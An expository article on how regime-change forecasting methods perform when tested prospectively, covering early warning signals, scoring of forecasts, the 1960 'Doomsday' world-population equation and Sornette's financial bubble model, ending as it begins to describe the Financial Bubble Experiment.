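# How well regime change forecasting methods have performed when tested prospectively

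## What a prospective test of a regime change forecast is

In the study of complex systems, a regime change is a fairly abrupt and lasting change in how a system behaves. The term does not refer here to one government replacing another. For example, as more cars join a motorway, traffic slows a little and then collapses into a jam that lasts as long as the road stays busy. Similarly, a canoe rights itself after small leans but capsizes if it leans too far. Ecologists often call such a change a "regime shift", and the examples in *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) include lakes that fill with algae, fisheries that collapse and grasslands that turn to desert.

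Forecasts of regime changes usually rest on a critical point, the moment or the value of some driving condition at which, according to a model, the system's behaviour must change. For the road, the driving condition is the number of cars. A tipping point is a critical point past which the system moves to another stable state and does not return when the condition reverses. The canoe has a tipping point, since shifting the weight back to the middle does not right it.

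Researchers have claimed to anticipate regime changes as different as epileptic seizures, population extinctions, market crashes and earthquakes (Lehnertz, 2024, *Time-series-analysis-based detection of critical transitions*). Much of the evidence comes from events that had already happened when the researchers chose their method. A prospective test is stricter because researchers must fix the method, its settings and the forecast before the events used to score the forecast happen.

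### Growth that runs into a date

Money at fixed interest grows at a constant rate, and each doubling takes as long as the last. In hyperbolic growth the rate itself rises with size, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. The simplest equation for it is

dN/dt = aN²

where N is the size of the growing thing, t is time and a is a constant. Dividing both sides by N² shows that 1/N falls by the same amount, a, every year. A quantity that falls steadily reaches zero on a definite date, and when 1/N is zero, N is infinite. Calling that date t∗, the solution is

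N = 1/(a(t∗ − t))

Suppose 40 years remain until t∗. N doubles whenever the remaining time halves, so the next three doublings take 20, 10 and 5 years, and infinitely many doublings fit within the 40 years. Mathematicians call t∗ a finite-time singularity.

No real quantity can become infinite, so forecasters read the date of the singularity as the latest time by which the pattern must break. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, treat the singularity as a mathematical idealisation that signals a coming change of regime. They also point out that slight acceleration is enough. If growth follows dN/dt = rN^(1+δ), any δ above zero produces a singularity. With δ = 0.1, each doubling takes only about 7% less time than the last, but the curve still reaches infinity on a finite date.

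The usual explanation for such growth is positive feedback. A larger population may invent more, and so feed more people. In a market, a rising price may draw in buyers who imitate one another and push it up further. Yan, Woodard and Sornette (2010), in *Diagnosis and Prediction of Tipping Points in Financial Markets*, compare a market in this condition to a ruler balanced upright on a finger. The ruler falls because its position is unstable, and which breath of air topples it is secondary. Their formula for a share price p is a variant of the one above:

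log p(t) = A + B(t∗ − t)^m, with B negative and m between 0 and 1

Under these conditions the price stays finite at t∗ while its rate of growth becomes infinite.

The date is the weak part of the forecast because it depends heavily on the estimated growth rate. In the simplest equation, the time left equals one divided by the current growth rate, so a quantity growing at 2.5% a year has 40 years left. If the true rate is 2%, it has 50 years, and if it is 3%, it has 33. Real data rarely allow a more precise estimate of the growth rate than that. Johansen and Sornette found that many different curves fitted their short, noisy series almost equally well, with errors that differed by a few percent at most. The equation also doesn't specify how the break will happen. It could come in the last year before t∗ or decades earlier, as a collapse or a gentle levelling off, and any of these would fit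 the forecast that "the pattern must break by t∗".

### Recovery that slows down

The other main idea applies to a system that sits near a resting state while small disturbances knock it about. Suppose it keeps a fraction φ of each disturbance from one time step to the next, and a fresh random disturbance with variance s² arrives at every step. If x is the distance from the resting state and e the new disturbance, then

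x(next) = φx + e

Once the process has settled, its variance V must reproduce itself at each step, so V = φ²V + s², which gives

V = s²/(1 − φ²)

The variance is 1.33s² at φ = 0.5 and 5.26s² at φ = 0.9, about four times as large, although the disturbances are the same size. The fraction φ is also the correlation between each measurement and the next, called the lag-1 autocorrelation.

Near certain kinds of critical point, the force that pulls the system back weakens and φ climbs towards 1, which is called critical slowing down. Forecasters usually look for it through rising variance and rising autocorrelation, which are known as early warning signals. Researchers tend to check both because variance also rises when the disturbances get bigger.

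*From trends to optimized forecasts* (Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues, 2026) describes how to turn the sign into a forecast by estimating the recovery rate α and extrapolating it to zero. For measurements a time Δ apart, α is related to φ by φ = e^(−αΔ). The right extrapolation depends on the type of critical point. As the driving condition changes steadily, α² falls linearly if a stable state vanishes at the critical point, whereas α itself falls linearly if a steady state gives way to oscillation. For a system whose recovery rate has dropped from 1 to 0.71 in 50 years, extrapolating α² puts the critical point about 50 years ahead, while extrapolating α puts it about 120 years ahead.

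Du Plessis and colleagues also list the conditions the methods require. The system must pass slowly through a critical point at which a stable state loses its stability. The random disturbances must be small and simple in structure, the measurements must be good and frequent enough, and the driving condition must move in one consistent direction. The researchers add that it is often unclear how to check whether a system meets these requirements.

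A forecaster may also be measuring the wrong thing, so a flat record is weak evidence of safety. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2026) analyses a system in which the measured quantity mixes a part that is about to tip with a part that is stable but noisy. In the paper's model, the variance of the tipping part grows as one over the square root of the distance to the critical point. If that part starts with a variance of 1 and the noisy part adds a constant 10, the total rises only from 11 to 12 over the first three-quarters of the distance, too little to notice easily, and reaches 20 only when 1% of the distance remains.

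Some researchers now train neural networks on simulated tipping events instead of tracking variance and autocorrelation. Du Plessis and colleagues write that these networks may give longer lead times but remain prone to false alarms on cases unlike their training data.

### Changes that give no such signal

Critical slowing down is associated with one of several routes into a new regime. *Tipping points in open systems* (2011) distinguished tipping that passes through a critical point from tipping caused by noise and tipping caused by the speed of change. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) adds external shocks as a fourth route.

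A shock pushes the system out of its old state all at once. One example is a sudden, large increase in fishing that drives a stock below the level from which it can recover. The stock's behaviour need not have changed beforehand.

In a chance jump, ordinary random disturbances add up until they push the system into a different state. The climate may have changed this way during the last ice age. Boettiger and colleagues describe a study that found no slowing down before 25 abrupt climate changes recorded in ice cores and attributed the changes to chance, though a later analysis reached a different conclusion.

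Fast forcing is the least intuitive route to a regime change. A marble stays in a bowl carried slowly across a room but rolls out if the carrier sets off too quickly, even though the bowl's depth never changes. *Tipping Phenomena and Points of No Return in Ecosystems* (2019) defines rate-induced tipping as what happens when a condition changes faster than some critical rate and the system fails to keep up with its moving resting state. *Probability of noise- and rate-induced tipping* (2016) reports the view that there is no reason to expect the usual warnings, since the resting state never loses its stability. *Tipping points in open systems* suggests that warnings may be possible in some special cases, where a change of coordinates turns the problem into an ordinary critical point.

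Recovery can also slow down and then speed up again in a system that changes smoothly and has no critical point. Boettiger and colleagues note that the rise in variance may look the same as it does near a critical point. A warning method can therefore fail even when the statistics are sound, because it is applied to the wrong kind of system.

### Three grades of evidence

A retrospective fit applies a method to an event that the researchers know happened. Early studies of critical slowing down in ancient climate records were of this type. *Early-warning indicators for rate-induced tipping* (2015) observes that these studies used the indicators as evidence about what had caused past events and predicted nothing. That use is legitimate, but it is weak evidence of how well a method forecasts, because the researcher has so many choices to make. Boettiger and Hastings point to the length of the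 moving window used to compute the variance and how far successive windows overlap, and the result can depend on both. Suppose someone tries ten window lengths with three ways of removing the long-term trend, and each version has a 5% chance of showing a spurious rise. If the 30 versions were independent, there would be a 79% chance that at least one showed a rise. In practice their results are strongly correlated, so the chance is lower, but it is still well above 5%.

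A pseudo-prospective test narrows this freedom because researchers fit the method on data up to some date and score it on later data they held back. *Forecasting the rates of future aftershocks of all generations is essential* (2019) is a careful example. It built earthquake forecasts for 1999 to 2003 from earlier records only, then moved the window forward one year at a time until it covered 2012 to 2016. Yan and colleagues did something similar for rebounds in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. They learned the pattern from prices before 1975, scored their alarms on the years from 1975 to 2009, and reported strong predictive power.

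Such a test cannot remove the researchers' own knowledge of the test period. The whole price record to 2009 was available when Yan and colleagues chose their definition of a rebound and the 40 days for which each alarm stayed in force. This knowledge can affect the result even if nobody cheats, because a model that did badly on the well-known crashes of the test period would probably never have reached the testing stage.

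In a prospective test, the forecast is recorded before the outcomes exist. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Geophysical Insights for Earthquake Forecasting* (Zhang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) calls this the gold standard, but also accepts a delayed version, in which the test happens later but the model has had no access to data from after the forecast date. *Design and Implementation of a 25-Yr Pseudoprospective Earthquake Forecasting Experiment in China* (2025) treats pseudo-prospective tests like its own as a preparatory or complementary step. Earthquake researchers have gone furthest with prospective testing and have shared testing centres for it. *Assessment of Point Process Models for Earthquake Forecasting* (2013) credits the prospective format with effectively ending concerns about overfitting, which means tuning a model to chance patterns in past data.

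We should expect scores to drop from one grade to the next. According to *Earthquake forecasting* (2013), a warning sign performs worse on future events than on the catalogue its inventors fitted it to, and past performance should be used only to make a preliminary choice among candidates.

A forecast about the future counts as a test only if it meets certain conditions. Zhang and colleagues require that the forecaster state the place, time and size in advance, and that anyone be able to judge success without further interpretation. Du Plessis and colleagues consider the time limit crucial. They count only forecasts with a fixed horizon, because a prediction that a system will tip at some unspecified date can never turn out false.

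### Keeping score

Suppose that in each of 1,000 months a method either gives a warning or does not. The base rate is the share of all months in which the event happens, here 2%. The hit rate is the share of events preceded by a warning, here 80%. The false alarm rate is the share of months without the event in which the method gave a warning, here 10%.

| | Warning | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
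| Event | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| No event | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 114 | 886 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the method's 114 warnings are right, or 14%. The cause is the low base rate. There are 49 quiet months for every eventful one, so even a modest false alarm rate produces many more false alarms than correct warnings. If the event happened in 20% of months, 67% of the same method's warnings would be right. The method also does poorly when judged by how many months it gets right, with 898 of 1,000 compared with 980 for a person who never warned of anything.

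The value of a 14% warning depends on what people can do with it. *Space-Time Earthquake Prediction* (Molchan, 2008) compares the cost of precautions with the loss they prevent. If a month of precautions costs b, an unprepared-for event costs a, and the precautions prevent the whole loss, then acting is worthwhile when the probability of the event exceeds b/a. A 14% warning therefore justifies any precaution that costs less than about a seventh of the loss it prevents. That covers keeping a fire crew on duty, but probably not evacuating a city.

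The Molchan error diagram is the standard plot of this trade-off, with the share of time under alarm on the horizontal axis and the share of events missed on the vertical axis. A forecaster who never raises an alarm misses every event and sits at the top left, while one who keeps the alarm on permanently misses none and sits at the bottom right. Random alarms catch events in proportion to the time they cover, so they fall on the diagonal between those corners. The further a method falls below the diagonal, the more skill it has. The example method misses 20% of events with 11.4% of its time under alarm, whereas random alarms covering the same time would miss 88.6%.

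The method catches 80% of events with warnings that cover 11.4% of the time. The ratio of these shares, called the probability gain, is 7, which matches the rise from a 2% base rate to a 14% chance after a warning. The difference between them is 0.69. *ANADEF* (2026), a recent earthquake study, prefers the difference because the gain becomes very large when alarms are short and events are few. For example, catching one event out of ten with alarms that cover a thousandth of the time gives a gain of 100, even though that one catch may have been luck.

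Regime changes are rare, so a prospective test may take years to collect even ten of them, and with so few cases every score is uncertain. If a method catches eight out of ten, its observed hit rate is 80%, but its true hit rate could be anywhere from 44% to 97%, according to the exact confidence interval that *ANADEF* uses for its own hit rates.

Most methods produce a score, and the user chooses the level at which it counts as a warning. The AUC summarizes performance across all possible levels in one number. It is the chance that a randomly chosen case with the event scores higher than a randomly chosen case without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With only its single alarm level, the example method has an AUC of 0.85 (counting ties as half), which many readers would consider strong. The AUC would still be 0.85 if the event happened in 0.2% of months, but fewer than 2% of the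 warnings would then be right. Lehnertz warns that high AUC values for rare transitions can be misleading for this reason.

All these scores should be compared with the score of a null model, a simple alternative forecast that takes no effort and needs no theory. The most basic null model forecasts the base rate every month. The Brier score averages the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for an event, 0 for none). Forecasting the 2% base rate every month scores 0.0196. The best possible use of the example method, forecasting 14% after a warning and 0.5% otherwise, scores 0.0177, an improvement of only about 10%.

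Better null models reproduce more of the system's ordinary behavior. Lehnertz describes random detectors that raise alarms as often as the method being tested, and surrogate data that keep the statistical properties of the original series but remove the supposed warning. The choice of null model matters a good deal. According to Boettiger and Hastings, a common test for a rising trend assumes independent points, but moving windows share most of their data, so with enough points the test gives a significant result whether or not a warning exists. Many studies make no comparison at all. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 141 papers that applied machine learning to earthquake forecasting and found that only 66.9% used a baseline, most often another machine-learning model or a very simple random one.

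### How a good record can mislead

The most common mistake is selection on the outcome, which means studying only cases where the event is known to have occurred. Someone who looked only at the 20 months in the table that had an event would find warnings before 16 of them and report 80% success, missing the 98 false alarms in the other months. Much early work on warning signals made this mistake, because collapsed lakes and ended ice ages are obvious case studies, while nobody lists the cases where a collapse didn't happen.

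Selecting cases because they collapsed can also mislead in a subtler way. In a Californian trial that reached the state's supreme court in 1968, an expert put the chance that a random person would match the culprit's description at less than 1 in 12 million, and the lower courts convicted a man who matched. The error, now called the prosecutor's fallacy, was to treat this as the chance that the man was innocent. In a large enough population an innocent person will match as well, and the police had searched for a match. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) showed that studying historical collapses can lead to the same mistake. In its simulations, populations that died out purely by chance often showed the warning signals anyway.

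Vague success criteria make it easier to count a forecast as correct afterwards. With a base rate of 2% a month, a forecast that an event will come "within the next few years" has a 64% chance of coming true by luck if the forecaster allows it 50 months. If milder events also count and the base rate doubles to 4%, the chance rises to 87%. Yan and colleagues define the end of a stock market bubble as the moment when a crash is most probable, and they estimate that about a third of bubbles end without one. Both a crash and a soft landing therefore fit the theory, so the forecaster has to say beforehand which price movement would count as a failure. They define a rebound as a day whose closing price is the lowest within 200 days on either side, which is a good model because anyone with the price series can check it.

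Publishing only successful forecasts can make a method look more accurate than it is. Suppose a forecaster makes 20 independent forecasts, each with a 15% chance of coming true. The chance that all 20 fail is 0.85^20, or about 4%, so there is a 96% chance of at least one hit, and the average number of hits is three. Yan and colleagues present their advance forecasts of the 2008 peak in the oil price and the 2009 fall of the Shanghai market under the heading "Successful case studies". Both forecasts may well have reflected real skill, but calculating a hit rate also requires the total number of forecasts made. When only the hits are published, readers cannot distinguish three hits out of three from three out of 20.

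## World population and the 13 November 2026 singularity

In November 1960, three researchers in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois published *Doomsday* in *Science*. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) forecast a finite-time singularity in which the world's population would approach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. They included the formula and its constants, so anyone can compare the forecast with the population of every year since, an unusually long prospective test of 66 years.

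### The fitted curve

Models of population usually assumed that crowding slows growth. Animals in a limited space compete for food, so the growth rate falls as numbers rise and the curve levels off, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster and colleagues proposed that people differ because they can communicate. A larger population can form larger coalitions against hazards, until humanity in effect plays as one person in a game against nature. On this view the growth rate should rise with the size of the population. They gave it the form a₀N^(1/k), where N is the population and a₀ and k are constants. This leads to

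dN/dt = a₀N^(1+1/k), with the solution N = K/(t₀ − t)^k

With k = 1 this is ordinary hyperbolic growth, and t₀ is the date of the singularity.

The researchers collected 24 published estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to 1958, and threw out any that seemed to copy another. A least-squares fit gave t₀ = 2026.87 ± 5.50 years, k = 0.990 ± 0.009 and K = 179 ± 14 billion. The law is therefore

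N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

and the 24 estimates typically lie about 7% from it. For 1975, the time left is 51.87 years. Raised to the power 0.99 this is 49.9, so the law gives 3.59 billion people.

The choice of 13 November was a joke. The predicted date of 2026.87 falls in mid-November, give or take a couple of days, and the 13th was von Foerster's birthday. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist at Rockefeller University, explained this to Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, and pointed to the error of five and a half years printed beside the date. That error puts the singularity anywhere from spring 2021 to spring 2032. Even this range is too narrow, because it covers only the uncertainty in fitting the curve to the 24 data points and leaves out the chance that growth would stop following the curve.

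Von Foerster and colleagues offered something like a test on past data. They wrote that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years using the evidence of his time, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30, while a forecaster in 1960 could do so to within about 10. They did not show their calculations. The improvement is smaller than it looks because each forecaster was closer to the date. Taking 800, 1600 and 1810 as rough dates for the first three, the errors are 24%, 26% and 14% of the time remaining, compared with 15% for 1960.

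They also reassured readers that they were extrapolating only 4% beyond their last observation, which is true in calendar years (68 years added to 1,958). But on their curve, the population doubled about five times between the year 0 and 1958, and would have to double infinitely many times in the next 68 years.

### The curve against the count

The table compares the law with United Nations estimates, in billions. The last column is a null model in which population keeps growing by 20% every ten years, as it did between 1950 (about 2.5 billion) and 1960 (about 3 billion).

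| Year | 1960 law | UN estimate | 20% a decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 5.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 7.5 |
| November 2026 | infinite | 8.3 | 10.2 |

The figure of 8.3 billion comes from *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026), which cites UN data.

For three decades the law's predictions were too low, by 12% in 1975 and 5% in 1990. The mathematician James Serrin asked "Is Doomsday on Target?" in *Science* in 1975, and the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in 1987. Umpleby lists both in *Papers on World Population*. The table supports his title, since the population was larger than the law predicted. Willms found the same in 1994, halfway to the date, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* By then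 the gap had almost closed, and the law's predictions overtook the real population at about that time. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the law's accuracy began to falter around 1993. By 2010 its prediction was 56% too high.

Retrospectives often praise the equation's early record. bdnews24.com (2026), in *1960 Science paper predicted human population doomsday on Nov 13, 2026*, repeats a report in *The Independent* that the equation beat most demographers' projections through the 1970s and 1980s. It may have done so, but the null model was more accurate than the equation in every row of the table. The null model was chosen with the outcome known and its starting figures are modern estimates, which weakens the comparison. Still, any forecaster in 1960 could have assumed, without a theory of coalitions, that the next decade would be like the last.

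The law had already begun to fail while its population totals still looked accurate. Its growth rate is 0.99 divided by the years remaining, or 1.5% a year in 1960, 1.9% in 1975, 2.7% in 1990 and 5.9% in 2010. Shendruk (2026) notes in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that actual growth peaked in the 1960s, just as the paper came out. From then on, the law predicted faster growth while actual growth slowed. The total stayed close to the curve for another two decades only because rapid growth in the 1960s had put the population above it.

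Doubling times show the break from hyperbolic growth more clearly than totals do. *News just in* (Hart, 2026) reports that the population reached 1 billion in 1805, 2 billion in 1926, 4 billion in 1974 and 8 billion in 2022, so the last three doublings took 121, 48 and 48 years. On a hyperbola, each doubling takes about half as long as the one before, so the doubling that began in 1974 should have taken about 24 years and ended around 1998.

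The law greatly overestimated both the size and the growth rate of the world's population in 2026. For the start of that year it gives 205 billion people. The stated error of five and a half years does not account for the gap. If we move the singularity to the far end of that range, in spring 2032, and leave the other constants alone, the law still gives 33 billion people in November 2026, growing at 18% a year. The real population was a quarter of that and growing at a little under 1%.

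### What the equation left out

The law makes the growth rate depend only on the size of the population. It has no separate term for births, so it cannot represent a fall in births per woman while the population rises. Hart gives a birth rate of 32 per thousand people in 1960. Even with no deaths, that rate caps growth at 3.2% a year, which the law passes around 1996. After that, the law required a birth rate above the 1960 record even if nobody died, and by the 2010s it required one that no country has had. Simple arithmetic could have shown this in 1960, and it would have put the latest date for the break much earlier than 2026.

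The birth rate fell, contrary to the forecast. Hart reports that it has halved to 16 per thousand, and that women had five children on average in 1960 and have 2.2 now. Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". This is a fair criticism of the equation but not of the whole paper, which ends by calling for smaller families. Von Foerster and colleagues wanted a "peoplo-stat", a thermostat for population, and calculated that it would have to cut the birth rate by about half and the average family to just above two children. The world has reached almost those figures, mostly without central control.

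The paper is vague about how the control would work. It lists legislation, heavy taxes on families with more than two children and emigration into space among the suggestions then in circulation. MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, asks whether the researchers had birth control or coercion in mind, and finds no clear answer in the text. Von Foerster's papers contain a long letter that a woman in Wolfville, Nova Scotia, sent him in November 1960. She had read about the forecast in *Time* and told him that women in her country had no real choice about pregnancy. If they could have only the children they wanted, she wrote, "our problem of over population would soon be regulated". The equation had no variable for that choice. Von Foerster replied that he agreed with everything she said.

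### Projection or forecast

*Science* printed several letters in reply. *Doomsday* (Robertson, Bond and colleagues, 1961) appeared in March 1961 with an answer from von Foerster and his co-authors, who stood by their calculations. At least one correspondent called the work "ridiculous", according to bdnews24.com. MacEachern found that von Foerster took one letter the journal sent him for an attack and wrote a withering rebuttal. He hurried to revise it when the journal told him at the last moment that the letter was a joke.

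A further reply, published in April 1962, was titled "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies". Demographers commonly use "projection" for a calculation of what follows from stated assumptions and "forecast" for a claim about what will happen. A projection is wrong only if its arithmetic is wrong, whereas a forecast is wrong if the future turns out differently. Whether the law failed therefore depends on whether it was a projection or a forecast.

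The 1960 paper can be read as a projection or a forecast. Its subtitle is a projection, since population reaches infinity "if it grows as it has grown" in the past. But the body also makes forecasts. Von Foerster and colleagues concluded "with considerable confidence" that technology would go on feeding everyone for at least three more generations, and they wrote that "we can predict doomsday within approximately 10 years". The food forecast has held up fairly well so far, but the doomsday forecast has not.

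If the equation's conditional wording excuses its errors, the same excuse applies to the demographers' projections, which also rested on assumptions. Admirers therefore cannot credit the equation with forecasting better than those projections early on and then excuse its later failure because its condition no longer held. A prospective test should score the numbers both sides published, whatever they called them.

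### Whether the researchers believed it

Von Foerster and his two coauthors probably did not expect an infinite population. Luis Rocha, a complex systems researcher who knew von Foerster and discussed the paper with him, objects to retrospectives that treat it as a failed prediction. He is responding to Javier Birchenall's *Science* article, *Demographic "doomsday" misses the mark* (2026), which credits the 1960 paper with a modelling innovation and some successful predictions before it ultimately failed. Rocha argues in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) that the paper was a tongue-in-cheek demonstration that no fixed curve can predict a system that adapts, and a plea to act on population growth before the planet's limits curbed it.

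The 1960 text supports the plea, but it supports the lesson about curves much less, since von Foerster and colleagues cited the small deviations from their curve over two thousand years as grounds for confidence in extending it. Rocha's evidence is a conversation decades after the paper, and with hindsight people can remember their intentions as better than they were. MacEachern, working from the archive, also doubts that von Foerster and colleagues believed in the date, but he finds the paper's purpose harder to determine. Von Foerster had trained as a magician, always defended the article in print as though it were serious, and never wrote about human demography again.

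Readers at the time had little evidence that the forecast was a joke. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* presented him as a man who foretold extinction "with earnest and scholarly equations". The formula also appeared in serious settings, including a Canadian parliamentary committee in 1963 and an abortion case before the US Supreme Court in 1971, according to bdnews24.com, which again follows *The Independent*. His private intention is therefore a weak defence of the forecast, because the people who used it had only the published version.

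Von Foerster and colleagues described the regime change that has since come, a fall in birth rates, but they recommended it and did not predict it. They gave no year for it and wrote that a control mechanism would be "extraordinarily difficult" to establish. The paper can be read more seriously as a success if the singularity stands for a regime change that must come before the date, but that forecast amounts to saying that growth could not accelerate for ever.

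### Moving the date

Johansen and Sornette later kept the idea of a singularity but moved it to 2052, give or take ten years. Their 2001 paper treated it as an idealised sign of a coming new regime. They knew that the growth rate had already peaked around 1970 and took this as evidence that the transition had begun. They did not see the 80-year gap between the peak and the singularity as a problem, because it was only about 4% of the two thousand years over which they traced the acceleration, but a margin that wide is useless for planning schools or food supplies.

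This forecast is very hard to refute, like any forecast that a pattern must break by some date. Only accelerating growth that continued past the 2060s could contradict it, which is impossible on a finite planet whether or not the theory is right.

Zaccone and Trachenko (2025), in *Global population crisis scenarios predicted by the most general dynamic model*, use an equation in which the growth rate is proportional to e^(Ky), where y is the size of the population and K can be positive or negative. The hyperbola of 1960 approximates the case where K is positive. They find that K switched from 0.072 to −0.032 around 1970, which removes the singularity, and that a return to the old regime could produce one as early as 2053. In another scenario, a sudden crisis leaves the Earth able to support only 2 billion people, and the population halves by 2064. They note that if K varies with time, the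 equation can describe a crossover between any of the growth patterns in the historical record. This helps in describing the past, but the equation can't be used to predict the next switch, since nothing in it determines when K will change. Although their abstract refers to "predictions for future scenarios", when the press reported the halving, Zaccone stated in Gizmodo's *The Global Population Could Crash by 2064, New Model Suggests* that it was "not a forecast" but an illustrative scenario, much the same defence as in 1962.

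Yakovenko (2025), in *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, went back to the original claim with data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He found that the population grew roughly exponentially for thousands of years, then somewhat faster, and became hyperbolic only around 1700, which he attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. This undercuts the premise that the world had followed a single law for two millennia. The hyperbola that fits the period after 1700 has its singularity in 2030, strikingly close to the date of 1960. But Yakovenko also found that the data leave this hyperbola in the 21st century, and he replaced the infinity with a rounded peak:

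N = C/√((2030 − t)² + 32²)

Here C is a constant, and 32 years sets the width of the peak. The formula behaves like the old hyperbola far from 2030, but near that year it flattens and then turns down.

The moved date can be tested because it comes with a curve of definite shape and size. If we set the curve to 8 billion in 2022, it peaks at about 8.2 billion in 2030, and in late 2026 it should be growing by only about 0.3% a year. The real population had already reached 8.3 billion by October 2026, after growing at roughly three times that rate since 2022. Yakovenko's constant may differ a little from the one used here, so the excess of 0.1 billion is only weak evidence against the curve, but the gap in growth rates is harder to explain that way. The estimates that Hart cites put the peak at 10.3 billion, towards the end of the century. If the population is still growing in the late 2030s,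 the prediction of a 2030 peak will have failed as well.

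## Stock market bubbles and the Financial Bubble Experiment

Market forecasts can be tested sooner than forecasts of world population, which take decades, because thousands of prices rise and fall every year and anyone can look them up afterwards. Didier Sornette, a physicist who became a professor of finance at ETH Zurich, has fitted finite-time singularities to share prices since the mid-1990s. As Sornette and Johansen recount in *Significance of log-periodic precursors to financial crashes*, he was trying to predict when pressure tanks for the European Ariane rockets would burst, and he came to think that crashes might have similar warning signs. In November 2009 his group sealed its first set of market forecasts and promised to publish all of them, whether or not they came true.

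### From herding to a formula

In the Johansen-Ledoit-Sornette model, traders copy one another. Each trader is either buying or selling, and decides by looking at a few neighbours and adding a private opinion. When imitation is weak, the private opinions cancel out. As it gets stronger, larger groups move together, until at a critical strength a small push can make nearly everyone sell at once. Sornette, Woodard and colleagues (2011), in *Clarifications to Questions and Criticisms on the Johansen-Ledoit-Sornette Financial Bubble Model*, describe the risk of a crash with a hazard rate, the chance that the crash comes in the next moment if it has not happened yet.

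Investors will hold shares through this danger only if the price rises fast enough to pay them for the risk. If a crash would cut the price by 25% and has a 4% chance of happening this month, the price has to rise about 1% in the month to compensate. As the hazard rate rises, the price therefore has to grow faster and faster. The total chance of a crash over the life of the bubble is still less than 100%, so some investors will get out unharmed, and it can be rational to stay in.

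The derivation assumes that imitation strengthens smoothly until it reaches the critical value. Brée and Joseph point out in *Testing for financial crashes using the Log Periodic Power Law model* (2013) that the model's inventors did not justify this assumption.

The second ingredient is a series of oscillations that speed up as the end approaches. Yan and colleagues trace them to a contest between trend followers, who buy because the price is rising, and value investors, who sell when it looks too high, with a delay between deciding and trading. They also suggest that the oscillations may reflect the way traders are organised, from individuals up through trading floors and banks to currency blocks. With the oscillations added, the price curve becomes

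log p(t) = A + B(t∗ − t)^m + C(t∗ − t)^m cos(ω log(t∗ − t) − φ)

The "log-periodic power law" is so named because its peaks are evenly spaced in the logarithm of the time left. The formula has seven parameters.

| Parameter | What it controls |
|---|---|
| t∗ | The date on which the bubble ends |
| A | The logarithm of the price on that date |
| B | How far the price still has to climb; negative in a bubble |
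| m | How late the acceleration comes: near 1 the curve is almost straight, near 0 it bends sharply at the end |
| C | The size of the oscillations |
| ω | How quickly one oscillation follows another |
| φ | Where in its cycle the oscillation stands |

The model's supporters found values of 0.33 ± 0.18 for m and 6.36 ± 1.56 for ω in past bubbles. With ω at 6.36, the time left until the bubble's end shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 from one peak to the next. A peak 270 days before the end would be followed by peaks about 100 and 37 days before it.

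### Estimating the end date

A computer searches for the seven values that bring the curve closest to the recorded prices. For any choice of t∗, m, ω and φ, it can calculate the best A, B and C with simple algebra, so it only has to search over four parameters. The search is still hard because many quite different combinations fit almost equally well. Sornette's group therefore keeps several good fits instead of relying on the best one.

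The researcher also has to choose where the data should begin, which is difficult because early in a bubble the price is only slightly above its normal value, and nobody knows when the bubble starts. Brée and Joseph checked the early studies of Hong Kong's Hang Seng index and found that for four of the eight bubbles, Johansen and Sornette had moved the start from the market's low point to a later date, in one case by two months and in another by more than three years. Some of these moves look sensible, since prices stayed flat for a long time after the low of December 1974. But the researchers knew when each crash had come, and a different start date gives a different forecast.

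For the sealed forecasts, the group replaced this judgement with many repeated fits. They fitted the formula to windows of between 110 and 1,500 days, moving the start and end dates in ten-day steps (Sornette, Woodard and colleagues, 2009, *The Financial Bubble Experiment*). They discarded fits with parameters outside an accepted range, then made ten artificial copies of each series with similar noise and fitted those as well. Each remaining fit gave a date for t∗. The middle 60% of these dates formed one forecast window, and the middle 90% formed a wider one.

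It is doubtful that such a spread of dates measures the real uncertainty. Brée, Challet and Peirano (2010), in *Prediction accuracy and sloppiness of log-periodic functions*, showed that the end date t∗ is among the parameters the data constrain least. Changing t∗ and the phase φ together hardly worsens the fit, so adding or removing a few prices can move t∗ a long way. They argued that this weakness makes the dates spread out across windows, and that the spread is not guaranteed to equal the true margin of error.

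They then tested the method on the easiest possible case, 1,000 artificial price series that followed the formula exactly, apart from noise of the size seen before Hong Kong's 1987 crash. The average estimate of t∗ was good from about 60 trading days before the end. But a real forecaster has only one series, and estimates from single series varied widely. Their standard deviation was about half the time left, so with 60 days to go, the 95% range ran from the present day to 120 days ahead.

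Sornette and colleagues replied that the problem is real but manageable with a better search method. They tested their method on artificial bubbles that ended on day 300, using the first 240 days of data. The average estimate was day 296, with a standard deviation of about 20 days, which they called significant skill. The two results are closer than the exchange suggests, since the standard deviation is a third of the time left in their test and half in the earlier one. Even their more favourable result gives a 95% range of about 20 to 100 days ahead for the end of the bubble. Both tests also used prices built to follow the formula, which real prices may not do.

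### Four sealed forecasts

The Financial Bubble Experiment was designed to test whether researchers can diagnose a bubble before it ends and whether they can predict a time window for its end more reliably than chance. Sornette and colleagues wrote that past data were not enough for this test because researchers keep adjusting their procedures, so the events they claim to predict become moving targets.

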